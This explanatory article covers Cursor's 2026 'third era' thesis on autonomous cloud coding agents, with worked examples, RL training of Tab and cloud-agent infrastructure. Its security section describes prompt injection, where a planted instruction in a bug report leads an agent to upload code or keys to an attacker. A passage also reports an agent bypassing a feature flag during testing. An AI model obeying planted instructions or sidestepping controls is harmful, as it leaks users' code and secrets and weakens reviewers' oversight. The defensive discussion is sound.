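# Anysphere's "third era" thesis: from code completion to autonomous cloud agents

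## What Anysphere claimed in February 2026

In late February 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Anysphere, published a short essay called "The third era of AI software development". Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Truell claimed that programming with AI had gone through two eras and was entering a third. In the first, AI completed code as programmers typed it. In the second, programmers directed agents one message at a time. Agents are language models that run in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until they judge a task finished. Truell wrote that agents were now beginning to work alone for hours on their own machines in a data center, and that within a year they would do the vast majority of development work.

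### Anysphere and Cursor

Four MIT classmates, Truell, Sualeh Asif, Aman Sanger and Arvid Lunnemark, founded Anysphere in 2022. According to Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, they first wanted to build autocomplete for the software mechanical engineers use to design parts. They gave it up because the market was stagnant, training data was scarce and they lacked expertise in the field. By mid-2022 they had turned to programming. GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, was an add-on to an existing editor and was improving slowly, so they decided to make a whole editor, which they built on the open-source code of Microsoft's VS Code. Truell told Anthropic, whose models Cursor uses, that work on the product began at the end of 2022 from the premise that "eventually all of software was going to flow through models". His 2026 essay gave a date for that change.

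The statistics in Truell's essay date from when Anysphere was still an independent startup, and growing very fast. Quartz (2026) gives its valuation as $2.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $29.3 billion after a funding round that November. In April 2026, while the company was raising another $2 billion, SpaceX, Elon Musk's space and AI company, announced an option to buy it for $60 billion. WTOP (2026) reported in June that SpaceX was going ahead, to gain an edge over Anthropic and OpenAI. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that SpaceX agreed to pay in stock, and the announcement came only days after SpaceX's shares began trading. The deal took effect on August 14, so anything Cursor has published since then comes from a SpaceX subsidiary, though The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* notes that Cursor keeps its name and Anysphere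 remains the legal entity. Cursor presented the sale mostly as a way to get computing power, saying that SpaceX's chips would let it train stronger models that cost less to run.

### One change, from request to merge

Truell wrote for programmers, and his argument depends on a few programming terms. A small code fix, adapted from a run described in The AI Engineer's newsletter article *AI Coding Tools*, shows what they mean.

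Suppose a program exports tables as plain text, with commas between the columns, and users complain that some rows come out mangled. Any field that contains a comma, such as "Smith, Jane", gets split into two columns. The program's files are in a repository, a shared store that also keeps the history of every change. A developer passes the complaint to an agent, which copies the repository onto a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from others on the same hardware, so that its mistakes don't affect anything outside. The agent finds the code that writes the export. Before changing it, the agent writes an automated test, a few lines of code that export a row containing a comma and check that the row comes out intact. The test fails, as it should, because the bug is still there.

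Then the agent changes the export code to put quotation marks around each field. Programmers look at such a change as a diff, a line-by-line listing of what it removes and what it adds. Here the diff might be as short as this:

```
- row = ",".join(fields)
+ row = ",".join(quote(f) for f in fields)
```

Next the agent runs all the tests in the repository. In The AI Engineer's version, two unrelated tests break, so the agent undoes half of its change and tries again until everything passes. It then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code, with the diff, the new test and a note on what it tried. The shared code stays the same until a developer reads the pull request, asks for any corrections and merges it. The developer reviews the fix without having written it or watched the agent work, and Truell expected this arrangement to become normal.

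### The argument in seven steps

Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, lists the essay at 660 words and dates it to February 26. According to daily.dev, a news aggregator for programmers, its three headings are "From Tab to agents", "Cloud agents and artifacts" and "The shift is underway inside Cursor". gu-log's commentary *Cursor's CEO Says It Out Loud* (2026), which credits Truell's X account as its source, gives the date as February 25, so he seems to have posted the text on X first and on the company blog a day later. The following breakdown of the argument into premises includes details from gu-log and from Wallstreetcn's *"AI Programming Star" Cursor CEO* (2026), a financial news report on the X version.

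1. AI-assisted programming has had three eras. The first was that of Tab, Cursor's autocomplete, which predicts the programmer's next edit and inserts it when the programmer presses the Tab key. It took over predictable, repetitive typing. The second was that of synchronous agents, which a developer directs turn by turn and waits for. The third is that of cloud agents, which work unattended on their own virtual machines and report back when done. Truell reckoned that the Tab era had lasted nearly two years and that the era of synchronous agents might not last one.

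2. Users have moved from Tab to agents. In March 2025 Cursor had 2.5 Tab users for every agent user, and by February 2026 it had two agent users for every Tab user. Many people, Truell added, no longer pressed the Tab key at all. The change had come slowly over the summer and then fast, and he tied the fast part to three new models: Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and Cursor's own Composer 1.5.

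3. Synchronous agents run into two limits. They need the developer's attention, since somebody has to read each answer and send the next instruction. They also run on the developer's own machine and compete for its resources. A developer can therefore keep only a few going at once.

4. Cloud agents remove both limits. Each has a virtual machine to itself, and the developer can hand over a task, turn to other work and come back hours later. The agent returns artifacts, meaning evidence of what it did, such as logs, video recordings and live previews of the running software. A developer can judge these quickly, without first reconstructing the history of each session, and for Truell that is what makes it practical to supervise many agents in parallel.

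5. The developer's job becomes defining problems and judging results. Truell's image for this was industrial: Cursor would help developers "build the factory that creates their software".

6. Many people at Cursor already work this way. Agents write nearly all of their code. They spend their own time breaking problems down, reviewing artifacts and code, and giving feedback, and they start several agents at once where they used to steer one to the end. Cloud agents created 35% of the pull requests that the company merged.

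7. Within a year, cloud agents will do the vast majority of development work. That puts the deadline in late February 2027.

The user ratio is easy to misread because it compares Tab with agents in general, and so documents the shift into the era that Truell thought was already ending. Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era*, a podcast interview with two Cursor engineers from the week of the essay, said in its introduction that cloud agents had overtaken the old editor, although the chart under discussion showed agents overtaking Tab. The main figure for the era of cloud agents is the 35%, which describes one company. It supports the forecast only if other firms follow the same path as Cursor, whose engineers build the agents themselves and can fix them when they fail.

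Truell's explanation for the speed of the change is also slightly wrong. Cursor announced Composer 1.5 on February 9, just over two weeks before the essay, so that model can't account for much of a shift that took months. Jonas Nelle, who co-heads engineering for Cursor's asynchronous agents, gave a more plausible list in the Latent Space interview. He named the earlier Opus 4.5 as well as Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, and described each as a jump in how well an agent could work out the details alone.

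Models also matter to the argument because synchronous agents face two different limits, the local machine's hardware and the developer's attention. Nelle and his colleague Alexi Robbins argue that local agents manage one or two tasks at a time, according to the notice for their May 2026 talk in Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026). Moving each agent to its own virtual machine addresses the hardware limit directly. The attention limit is harder to address, because an agent that gets stuck every ten minutes needs its developer just as often in a data center as on a laptop. Cloud agents free the developer only to the extent that their models let them finish a task and check the result without help.

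### A product launch two days earlier

On February 24, two days before the essay reached the company blog, Cursor released cloud agents that could check their work by using a computer as a person would, opening programs, clicking and typing. Cursor had offered cloud agents since June 2025, but Nelle told Latent Space that the earlier ones typically worked on blank virtual machines with nothing set up for the project. They could read and write code but couldn't run it to see whether it worked. He compared this to a programmer who can only sight-read, and said that he would be very bad at the job himself under those conditions.

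*Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, the launch announcement by Nelle and Robbins, describes another small fix. Cursor's interface had a fixed label, "Read lints" (a linter is a program that scans code for likely mistakes), and the engineers asked an agent to make the label report what the linter had found. The agent wrote two versions, "No linter errors" for a clean file and "Found N errors" otherwise. It then opened the Cursor desktop app, tried a file with several errors and a file with none, and sent back a video of itself checking the label. The video shows that the label works in the cases on screen, but not whether the code behind it is good. Nelle said a video is "not a substitute for reviewing code", but is a much easier place to start than a giant diff.

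In the announcement, Nelle and Robbins put the cloud agents' share of merged pull requests at "more than 30%", a less precise figure than Truell's. They also wrote that Cursor had been using the new agents internally for the previous month, so the way of working that Truell presented as the industry's near future was, in its full form, about a month old at his company.

He was also openly promoting a product. According to Wallstreetcn, he called the new release a "preliminary but important step" toward the third era. His commercial motive is a reason to ask exactly what the numbers measure, but it doesn't make them false, and a company that sells cloud agents is in a better position than most to notice that people have begun to rely on them.

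### Truell's own reservations

Truell conceded that the approach was not ready to become standard practice. One obstacle he named was flaky tests, automated tests that sometimes fail even though the code is correct. A programmer working alone can tolerate a few because she knows which ones they are and reruns them. Truell wrote that at industrial scale, a flaky test or broken environment becomes "a failure that interrupts every agent run".

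For example, suppose a repository has 20 flaky tests, and each fails at random 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 pass on correct code is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one run in five raises a false alarm. A developer who runs the tests five times a day gets about one false alarm a day and ignores it. Fifty agents running them at the same rate get about 45 a day, and each time an agent may stop or try to fix code that isn't broken.

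The other obstacle was access, because somebody has to give agents the tools and background knowledge that a human developer has. According to Cursor's *Cloud Agents* documentation, a usable environment includes copies of the repositories, the outside software that the project relies on, passwords and keys, the commands that start the program, and a network connection. On an old system, much of this may exist only on certain people's laptops or in their heads.

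Both obstacles concern the environment in which agents work. Two months earlier, Truell had sounded more worried about the code itself. *Cursor CEO warns vibe coding builds 'shaky foundations'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his warning against vibe coding, the habit of letting AI write software without looking at the code. He said that if developers do this for long enough, "things start to crumble". The warning is compatible with the essay as long as developers in the third era keep reading code, and Truell did list code review among the things Cursor's developers spend their time on. But artifacts are attractive because they let a developer get through more work while reading less of it, and the more agents she runs, the more tempted she will be to watch the video and skip the code.

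By April the company was describing the present more modestly. In *Meet the new Cursor*, which announced a redesigned product called Cursor 3, Truell and Asif again spoke of a third era in which fleets of agents work autonomously, but they added that a lot of work remained. They wrote that engineers were "still micromanaging individual agents" and losing track of conversations as they jumped between terminals and windows. Truell and Asif had good reason to emphasize this problem, since the new product was meant to fix it. Even so, their description is very different from that of a developer who hands over a task and comes back hours later to a finished result.

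## Autocomplete and turn-by-turn agents: the first two eras

Code editors had autocomplete long before they had language models. A programmer could type the start of a name such as "InfoRow" and press a key to have the editor fill in the rest. Pike (2025), in *The Era of Tab Continuation*, points out that this only finished words and phrases the programmer had already begun, while a language model can continue the work itself. Cursor's Tab can also predict edits far from the cursor.

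### How Tab predicts an edit

Language models are commonly adapted to code editors through fill-in-the-middle, in which the model receives the code before and after the cursor and generates the code in between. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training, uses this method. Fill-in-the-middle suits new code, but programmers spend much of their time changing existing code.

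Suppose a developer adds a second input, `encoding`, to a function called `export(rows)`. She has nothing more to type at the cursor, but every call to the function is now missing an input, so her next edit will probably be to one of those calls. Tab can take her there, perhaps in another file, and suggest the change. She can work through the rest by pressing the Tab key.

To predict this, the model needs her latest edits as input, because the other lines look fine on their own. According to Cursor's Japanese product page *次のアクション予測* ("Predicting the next action"), Tab uses the current task, recent changes and related files. It can suggest edits of several lines, jumps between files, and refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does.

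### What "low-entropy" means

Truell's word for the work that Tab took over, as both gu-log and Wallstreetcn report it, was "low-entropy". In information theory, entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible continuations of a piece of code have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

```
H = -(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)
```

A developer halfway through a loop much like the three above it might have only two plausible ways to finish, with probabilities of 95% and 5%. The first contributes about 0.07 bits of entropy and the second about 0.22, for a total of 0.29, much less than the 1 bit of a coin toss. A developer who opens an empty file to start a new feature might have eight equally likely ways to begin, so the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

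A better model can lower the entropy only if the code contains clues that a weaker model missed. Often the missing information is the developer's intent, which no file records. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, their account of how Cursor trained Tab, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that in such cases even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning couldn't know what the user will do next. They conclude that the model should then suggest nothing.

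### Learning when to stay silent

Tab runs every time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, which in 2025 meant more than 400 million requests a day. If it showed its best guess each time, most developers would probably turn it off.

GitHub Copilot dealt with the problem by adding a filter. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Jackson and his coauthors wanted to train Tab itself to hold back, since the model already had a far richer representation of the code than 11 features could provide. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to take the actions that were rewarded well.

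They illustrate the reward with simple numbers. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns -0.25, and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

```
0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25
```

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will show a suggestion above that point and show nothing below it. For the half-finished loop, showing the likelier continuation gives an average reward of 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70. In the empty file, even the best guess has a chance of only 12.5%, so showing it would give an average reward of -0.125, which is worse than showing nothing.

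The 25% threshold equals the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the reward, so raising the penalty to 0.75 would move the threshold to 50%. By setting these numbers, Cursor decides how many bad suggestions a developer should put up with for each good one. Its actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and whether Tab can jump elsewhere and suggest more.

"Low-entropy" only roughly describes what Tab does well, because the rule's threshold depends only on the probability of the best guess. If one continuation has a 50% chance and 64 others share the remaining 50% equally, the entropy is 4 bits, higher than for the empty file, yet Tab should show its guess.

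To train the model, Cursor used a policy gradient method, which adjusts it in the direction

```
average of [ reward × ∇ log π(action | state) ]
```

Here the state is the developer's code at that moment, the action is a suggestion or silence, and π is the probability the model gives that action. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the model's internal numbers that would raise this probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The average must be taken over the current model's actions, so data collected before an update no longer matches the model after it. Cursor therefore sent new versions to users throughout the day. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Context Engineering & Coding Agents with Cursor*, a write-up of a talk, puts the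 delay between a user's response and its effect on the model at roughly 30 minutes.

The training signal is plentiful and easy to collect, but crude. RLinf's imitation counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if she types something else or does nothing for 10 seconds. A developer who accepts a suggestion, then notices a mistake and deletes the suggestion a minute later, has still trained that model to make the same kind of suggestion again.

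Even so, the training seems to have worked. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the new Tab model's release to September 12, 2025. The model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted by fewer that they didn't want. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of the 790 that the new model would show in the same situations, and rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

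### One bug fix with a synchronous agent

Autocomplete helps most when typing is the slow part of the job. With a bug, the slow part is usually finding the cause, and a developer who uses Tab has to do that herself before there is anything to complete. A synchronous agent starts from her description of what she wants, information that Tab often lacks.

The table export from the earlier example now puts quotation marks around every field. A customer complains that a product named `6" pipe` still breaks the table, because the inch mark looks like the end of the field. The developer describes the complaint to an agent in her editor and asks for a fix.

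The model can't open a file by itself. It generates a request to search the repository, and the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and an environment, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model works from. The agent finds the function that adds the quotation marks. The usual convention in such files is to double any mark inside a field, so it makes this edit:

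```
- return '"' + field + '"'
+ return '"' + field.replace('"', '""') + '"'
```

Next it runs the tests, and one fails. The program that prints warehouse labels uses the same function, and its labels now read `6"" pipe`. The agent restores the old function, writes a separate one for exports and runs the tests again, and they pass. The model then replies without requesting another tool, which ends the loop, and the developer sees a short explanation and the diff.

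She reads it and remembers that the company's own import program has to read these files back in. Nobody wrote a test for that, so passing the tests didn't show that the import works. She tells the agent to check the import as well, which starts a second turn.

gu-log sums up what made agents useful as more context, more tools and longer sequences of actions. In this example the context includes the customer's complaint and the failed test, and the tools let the agent search and run code as well as write it. The longer sequence matters most, because the result of each action arrives before the agent takes the next. When Tab makes a bad suggestion, the rejection helps to train a future version of the model. The agent's bad edit produced a failed test within seconds, and the agent could repair it in the same turn.

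The developer still chose the problem, judged the fix and supplied the one fact missing from both the request and the tests. In *The Factory Model*, a February 2026 essay on the same three-part history, Osmani writes that developers in this second generation were "still present for every step", holding the context and catching mistakes as they happened. Speed matters a lot in this arrangement because the developer is waiting. *How Cursor Shipped its Coding Agent to Production*, an article written with help from Cursor's Lee Robinson, reports that most turns with Composer finished in under 30 seconds.

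### The models of early 2026

Truell credited Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3 and Composer 1.5 with speeding up the shift to agents, but these models were only weeks old when he wrote. Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) dates Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 to February 5, and attributes the earlier jump in performance to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Opus 4.5. In a post tagged "november-2025-inflection", Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes another developer who judged Opus 4.5 and its successors "an order of magnitude better" at coding than models only months older. The models Truell named probably sped up a change that Opus 4.5 had already started.

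Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Latent Space that developers were moving from handing over tasks of between 30 seconds and three minutes to tasks of between three minutes and three hours. Better models explain only part of this increase. One run he demonstrated took half an hour partly because the agent also started the program and tested its change from end to end, which earlier cloud agents had no way to do. Nelle also warned that the code got sloppy if models ran for too long without anyone cleaning up after them.

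In Nelle's demonstration, the main agent ran on Opus but had a helper agent explore the code using Composer, a faster model, because the job meant reading many files. According to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor built version 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same underlying model, and had it generate "thinking tokens", text in which it reasons about the code and plans its next steps. Cursor later adapted Tab's training method to Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing versions to users and turning their responses into rewards. This is harder than it was for Tab, where the user either accepts a suggestion or doesn't, because a developer who corrects an agent may be unhappy with its work or may have changed her mind.

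All three models were soon out of date. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* compares Composer 2.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and places it third on several independent coding benchmarks.

### Where the boundaries lie

Truell's eras describe what developers mainly use, so a tool can remain available after its era ends. In September 2026 Cursor's free plan still included a limited number of Tab completions, according to ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, a page that tracks its prices. Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that SpaceX has renamed the editor Grok Build. The differences between one era's tools and the next are less obvious than the eras' names suggest, and a few borderline cases help to show where they differ.

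A Tab edit that runs through several files is still autocomplete. If a developer renames a function and presses Tab twelve times to update twelve files, the result may be the same diff that an agent would produce. But the developer started the change and approved each piece of it, and Tab never ran the program to see whether it still worked.

A chatbot that only proposes code is harder to classify. It isn't autocomplete, but it belongs before the agents. A developer pastes a broken function into ChatGPT, reads the answer and copies it back into her editor. She gives instructions turn by turn, as she would with a synchronous agent, but the chatbot can't open the other files or run a test, so she has to copy the results back and forth. Truell's essay has no category for it, although *How Cursor Shipped its Coding Agent to Production* counts this kind of copying and pasting as the first of three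 waves of AI programming.

Both cases point to the same boundary between the first two eras. An agent acts, receives the result and uses it to choose its next action, while Tab and the chatbot leave that to the developer. The boundary is fairly sharp because it depends on how the software works.

The line between synchronous and cloud agents is much less clear. Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in a terminal on her laptop, goes to lunch and finds a finished fix half an hour later. The agent ran on her machine, which puts it in Truell's second era, but it worked unattended for as long as Nelle's cloud agent did.

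Duration isn't a very useful way to separate the eras. According to a summary by the company AI Engineer, a speaker at its 2026 World's Fair put the period of synchronous agents at roughly an hour of work, far above Nelle's upper limit of three minutes. The two may have been measuring different things, since an agent can finish in minutes what would take a person an hour. If so, the boundary depends heavily on how the work is timed.

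Where an agent runs seems a poor way to separate the second era from the third, although it looks clearer because an agent runs either on the developer's machine or somewhere else. Gradient Institute's *AI in software engineering* dates Claude Code to February 2025, and cloud agents from GitHub and OpenAI to May of that year. If running in the cloud defined the third era, that era would have begun only three months after Claude Code appeared. This definition would also, oddly, split a single task between two eras if the agent moved partway through. Every's *What the team behind Cursor knows about the future of code* describes a coming arrangement in which a developer starts an agent on her laptop and hands it to a remote server when she closes the lid.

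The remaining measure is human attention, meaning how much an agent gets done between the developer's decisions. This explains why the cloud agents of 2025 changed so little at first. The speaker at the World's Fair recalled that early asynchronous agents would hit an error and soon come back, so they needed nearly as much supervision as before. By this measure they belonged to the second era despite running in a data center, while the laptop agent that worked through lunch belonged to the third.

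The drawback of using attention as the measure is that it depends on the developer as much as on the software. One person approves every command before an agent runs it, while a colleague with the same agent on the same machine lets it work until it finishes. Attention is also hard to measure, because a company can easily record where an agent ran, but not easily whether anyone was watching. A count of cloud agents' pull requests would include a change that a developer had corrected every few minutes, and leave out one that an agent on a laptop had finished unattended.

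## How cloud agents work and why they allow parallel work

A developer can leave an agent alone only if it can start the program, try out its own change and wait for slow tests without losing track of its task. When the agent runs on her laptop, she often does these things for it, or at least notices when they go wrong. Most of the engineering behind Cursor's cloud agents is meant to let them work without her for a while.

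### From a Slack message to a pull request

In the interview with Latent Space, Nelle showed how a cloud agent had fixed a bug in Cursor's own website. If a user attached several images to a prompt and removed some before sending it, the agent receiving the prompt still got all the images. Nelle didn't say how the run began, but much of Cursor's development now begins in Slack, a workplace chat program. Suppose a colleague describes the bug there and someone replies "@cursor fix this".

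According to Cursor's *Slack* documentation, the agent reads the whole thread, so everything people have said about the bug becomes part of its instructions. Cursor then identifies the repository from names and keywords in the message, the person's recent work, or the team's default settings. For a bug, the agent posts a short plan in the thread before it changes any code, so people can object.

Next the agent needs a machine with a copy of the repository and all the software the program depends on. Setting this up on an empty machine can take over an hour for a big project. Cursor's *Cloud Agent Builds* describes how the company does this work in advance. It prepares a machine, runs the installation and saves a snapshot, which is a copy of everything on the disk. The agent's virtual machine starts from the latest good snapshot. The snapshot doesn't include what was in memory, so the machine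 has to restart databases and other running programs. If an update breaks the installation, the new snapshot fails and agents keep using the old one.

The agent then reproduces the bug by starting the website inside its virtual machine, opening it in a browser and operating it through the screen. The model receives a screenshot and returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The harness performs the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. In Nelle's example, the agent attached some images, removed all but one and sent the prompt, but five images still arrived. It recorded this on video, changed the code and recorded the same steps again, and this time only one image arrived.

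The first video matters as much as the second because software that works after a change might have worked before it too. Together, the videos show that the agent found the bug and that its change fixed it, at least for the steps shown. Nelle said that hard-to-reproduce bugs had benefited more than any other kind of task, and that a developer might now merge such a fix in 90 seconds. Reproducing a bug makes the run longer, so Cursor had its agents do it unprompted only when they were fairly sure it would help.

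The agent needed a whole desktop for this, because choosing images to upload opens a file window outside the browser. In other tests, an agent can avoid using the mouse. In another of Nelle's examples, an agent had written a new error message for passwords and keys that were too long to save. Without being told how to test the message, it opened the browser's developer tools and ran a line of code that filled the field with 5,000 copies of the letter A.

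Agents now do many of the small chores that can also bring a developer back to her desk. Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that added links to source code on the pages of Cursor's plugin store. A feature flag, a switch that hides unfinished work from users, blocked the page it needed to test. The agent bypassed the flag, recorded a video of itself clicking the links, and restored the flag before submitting its change. It also merged in other people's recent work and resolved the conflicts. The video would have looked the same if the agent had not restored the flag, so somebody still had to look at the diff.

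When the fix for the image bug is ready, the agent opens a draft pull request with its videos and screenshots, and a notification appears in Slack. A reviewer can also take over the agent's desktop and try the website herself. Shared servers then run the project's tests on the pull request, a step called continuous integration (CI). The agent can stop here and resume when a test fails or a reviewer comments. According to Cursor's *Capabilities* page, the agent automatically tries to fix failed CI tests at most ten times on one pull request.

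Some runs end without any change to merge. Someone at Cursor used Slack to ask an agent to explain a security flaw that let a web page read the user's clipboard. The agent built a page that exploited the flaw, recorded the attack on a harmless test value and posted a summary in the thread. Another agent spent 45 minutes clicking through Cursor's documentation site to check that everything worked.

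### Surviving outages and long waits

When an agent crashes on a laptop, the developer usually notices and restarts it. A cloud agent may crash with nobody watching, and a crash is more likely the longer it runs. If the chance of an interruption is 1% per hour, a three-minute task will almost never be interrupted, but a ten-hour task will be interrupted about 10% of the time.

Cursor's first design was fragile in this way. In *What we've learned building cloud agents*, Ma explains that a server would pick up a waiting agent and run its loop to the end, an approach copied from what works on a laptop. This early version often reached only "one 9" of reliability, or 90%. Cursor then moved the loop to Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that another server can carry on if one fails. Ma writes that this change alone raised reliability above two 9s, or 99%. He doesn't define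 a failure, but if the figures refer to runs, a developer who starts ten a day would go from losing one every day to losing one every ten working days.

The new design also separates the agent's loop, the machine it works on and the record of the conversation, which sit together on a laptop. While the agent handling the image bug waits for a review, Cursor can shut down its virtual machine, and the developer can still read the conversation on her phone. If a step fails after half an answer has reached her screen, the app detects the retry, removes the partial answer and shows the new one. One agent can also use several machines, for instance by giving a machine that can't change code to a helper that only needs to read it.

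Shutting down the machine is useful only if the agent can later resume where it left off. Cursor does this with hibernation, which saves the machine's memory as well as its disk. Nelle gave the example of a browser open at a particular page, which would still be open when the machine resumed. Cognition, a rival company, uses the same technique and says in *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* that it took longer to build than any other part of its infrastructure. Without hibernation, a company has to either pay for an idle machine until the reviewer replies or discard the session.

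### Which decisions belong to the agent

At first Cursor's engineers didn't trust the model much, so after every task their harness checked the work again, then forced the agent to save its changes and send them to the repository. As models improved, Ma and his colleagues replaced these fixed steps with tools that the agent could choose when to use.

When CI tests failed, the old harness fetched the error logs and copied them to the virtual machine. Now the agent gets the logs itself, using a command-line tool for GitHub, the site that hosts the code. If the logs don't explain the failure, the agent can look at an earlier run or another person's pull request, which the old harness could do only if an engineer had planned for it. Work across several repositories also used to need special code. Cursor now tells the agent where the repositories are and lets it decide how to coordinate the changes.

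Cursor has kept more structure where models are weaker. A separate helper agent, with its own instructions and a model chosen for the job, does most of the clicking and looking at screens. It may go through many screenshots, but it sends the main agent only a short report. The main agent still decides when to call the helper.

In *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, Hogan and Saripalli recall that agents were bad at running Cursor's own code because starting it took many commands with options that were easy to get wrong. Written instructions helped only a little, since the commands were still convoluted. The engineers then built anydev, a command-line tool, to do this job instead of the model. It starts everything the program needs and restarts long-running jobs when they fail. It makes sense to let the model decide how to test a change, since that takes judgment, but restarting a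 crashed server takes none, so ordinary software can do it every time.

Cursor also encourages cloud agents to ask fewer questions. A local agent that stops for permission usually gets an answer quickly, but a cloud agent could wait for hours. If it doesn't ask, though, it may spend those hours working from a wrong guess. In the interview, Nelle's colleague gave the example of asking for a toggle switch and getting a checkbox. She used to discover such mistakes only after downloading and running the code, but with a video she sees them immediately.

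### Environments that fail quietly

Cursor's engineers think a cloud agent's performance depends mainly on its environment. A laptop already has the programs, passwords and settings its owner needs, and a cloud machine has to reproduce them. Ma writes that when something is missing, the agent often keeps running but does slightly worse work, and people blame the model. For example, an agent that can't start the database may still write plausible code and submit it without properly testing it.

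Even the basic setup took work at Cursor, because most of its developers use Macs and the cloud machines run Linux. The setup also breaks as the code changes, so the company built a system to repair it. Agents can inspect their own environment for missing passwords, blocked websites and failed installations. An automation called Cloud Doctor regularly looks for these problems, tries to distinguish temporary failures from lasting ones, and can open a pull request with a fix. It also reads records of earlier runs to find where an agent wasted time, and may rewrite a misleading instruction or simplify a command. Hogan and Saripalli give this work much of the credit for the growing share of Cursor's code that cloud agents write.

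Other companies start from a less favorable position. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* says an agent can prepare a project in under ten minutes, but users reported mixed experiences in *Cloud Agents with Computer Use*, Cursor's forum thread for the February launch. One reported excellent results building payments and Google login. Another couldn't see himself using the agents on an ordinary business application, mainly because of logins, and wasn't sure he would trust them with a test database. Cursor's setup guide handles logins by storing a username and password for the agent and, if necessary, the key that generates two-factor codes, but a company has to be willing to hand those over.

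Cursor itself caused some failures. In the forum thread *Cursor Cloud Agent setup fails every time*, someone replied that the problem was "a known infrastructure issue". In *Terrible cloud agent experience*, a leftover line in a settings file had made agents start from an old snapshot instead of the user's new environment. People with working setups seldom post in such threads, so the threads don't show how common these problems are. The old snapshot is a good example of what Ma describes, because the agents started normally but had the wrong tools.

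### Secrets, networks and planted instructions

Cloud agents run commands without asking for approval. This takes less of the developer's attention, but it makes prompt injection more dangerous. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, an attacker might add a line to a bug report telling the agent to upload the repository to the attacker's server.

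Cursor's *Security overview* lists several protections. Each agent runs in its own virtual machine, isolated from other customers' agents, and can open only the repositories that the person who started it could already open. Neither measure stops a planted instruction from making the agent send code to an attacker, because the agent has legitimate access to that code. Restricting network connections to approved addresses can stop this.

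By default, though, Cursor's agents have full internet access, according to its *Secrets & Network* page. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that its cloud agent, Codex, can use the internet while it sets up a project but then loses access unless the user allows it. Strict limits can get in the way of ordinary work. A user in Cursor's launch thread described an agent that struggled for a long time to set up a standard website because the list of approved addresses left out Google's font servers. But customers can easily make the limits too loose by accident. The agent uploads its videos to an Amazon storage address, and a customer who approves every similar address in the region to save trouble also lets the agent upload code to an attacker's storage.

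Cursor can replace the values of passwords and keys with "[REDACTED]" wherever they would appear in the agent's conversation or in the code it saves. The real values remain on the virtual machine because the program needs them to run. A hijacked agent could therefore run a command that sends a key elsewhere without the model seeing the key, and only the network limits could block it. Redaction can also damage code. In *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, a user reported that agents had overwritten ordinary values in unrelated lines because those values happened to match a stored setting.

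Agents open their pull requests as drafts. The last protection is human review before merging, which Cursor describes as one of the layers that limit the risk.

### Do the two limits disappear?

Truell's case for cloud agents was that they remove two limits on synchronous ones, the local machine and the developer's attention.

He is mostly right about the machine. Agents running on one laptop slow it down and also interfere with each other. Developers can give each agent a separate copy of the files, but the agents still share the laptop's network ports, the numbered channels through which programs communicate. Nelle described agents shutting down each other's programs to free a port. Running each agent on its own virtual machine in the cloud prevents these conflicts and lets the developer close her laptop. Cursor tells customers they can run as many agents as they want.

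Parallel work still has other limits. All the agents send their code to the same CI servers, and Nelle said that Cursor's servers had recently broken under the load. He compared running ten times as many agents to hiring ten times as many people. Agents also cost money for as long as they work, and he expected companies to spend thousands of dollars a month per developer.

The limit on attention is harder to judge, but research on human-robot interaction offers a way to estimate it. If one person looks after several robots, each can work alone for a while before it needs her again. The number she can keep busy is called the fan-out:

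```
fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time
```

Suppose an agent works alone for 60 minutes, and the developer then spends 20 minutes reading its work and writing the next instruction. Three other agents can work while she does this, so the fan-out is (60 + 20) / 20, or 4. If videos and a tested result cut her 20 minutes to 10, the fan-out rises to (60 + 10) / 10, or 7.

She was already busy all the time with four agents and is just as busy with seven, but she can now deal with six results an hour instead of three. Longer runs don't necessarily let her supervise more agents. If an agent works for two hours and returns a change that takes 20 minutes to check, the fan-out is still 7.

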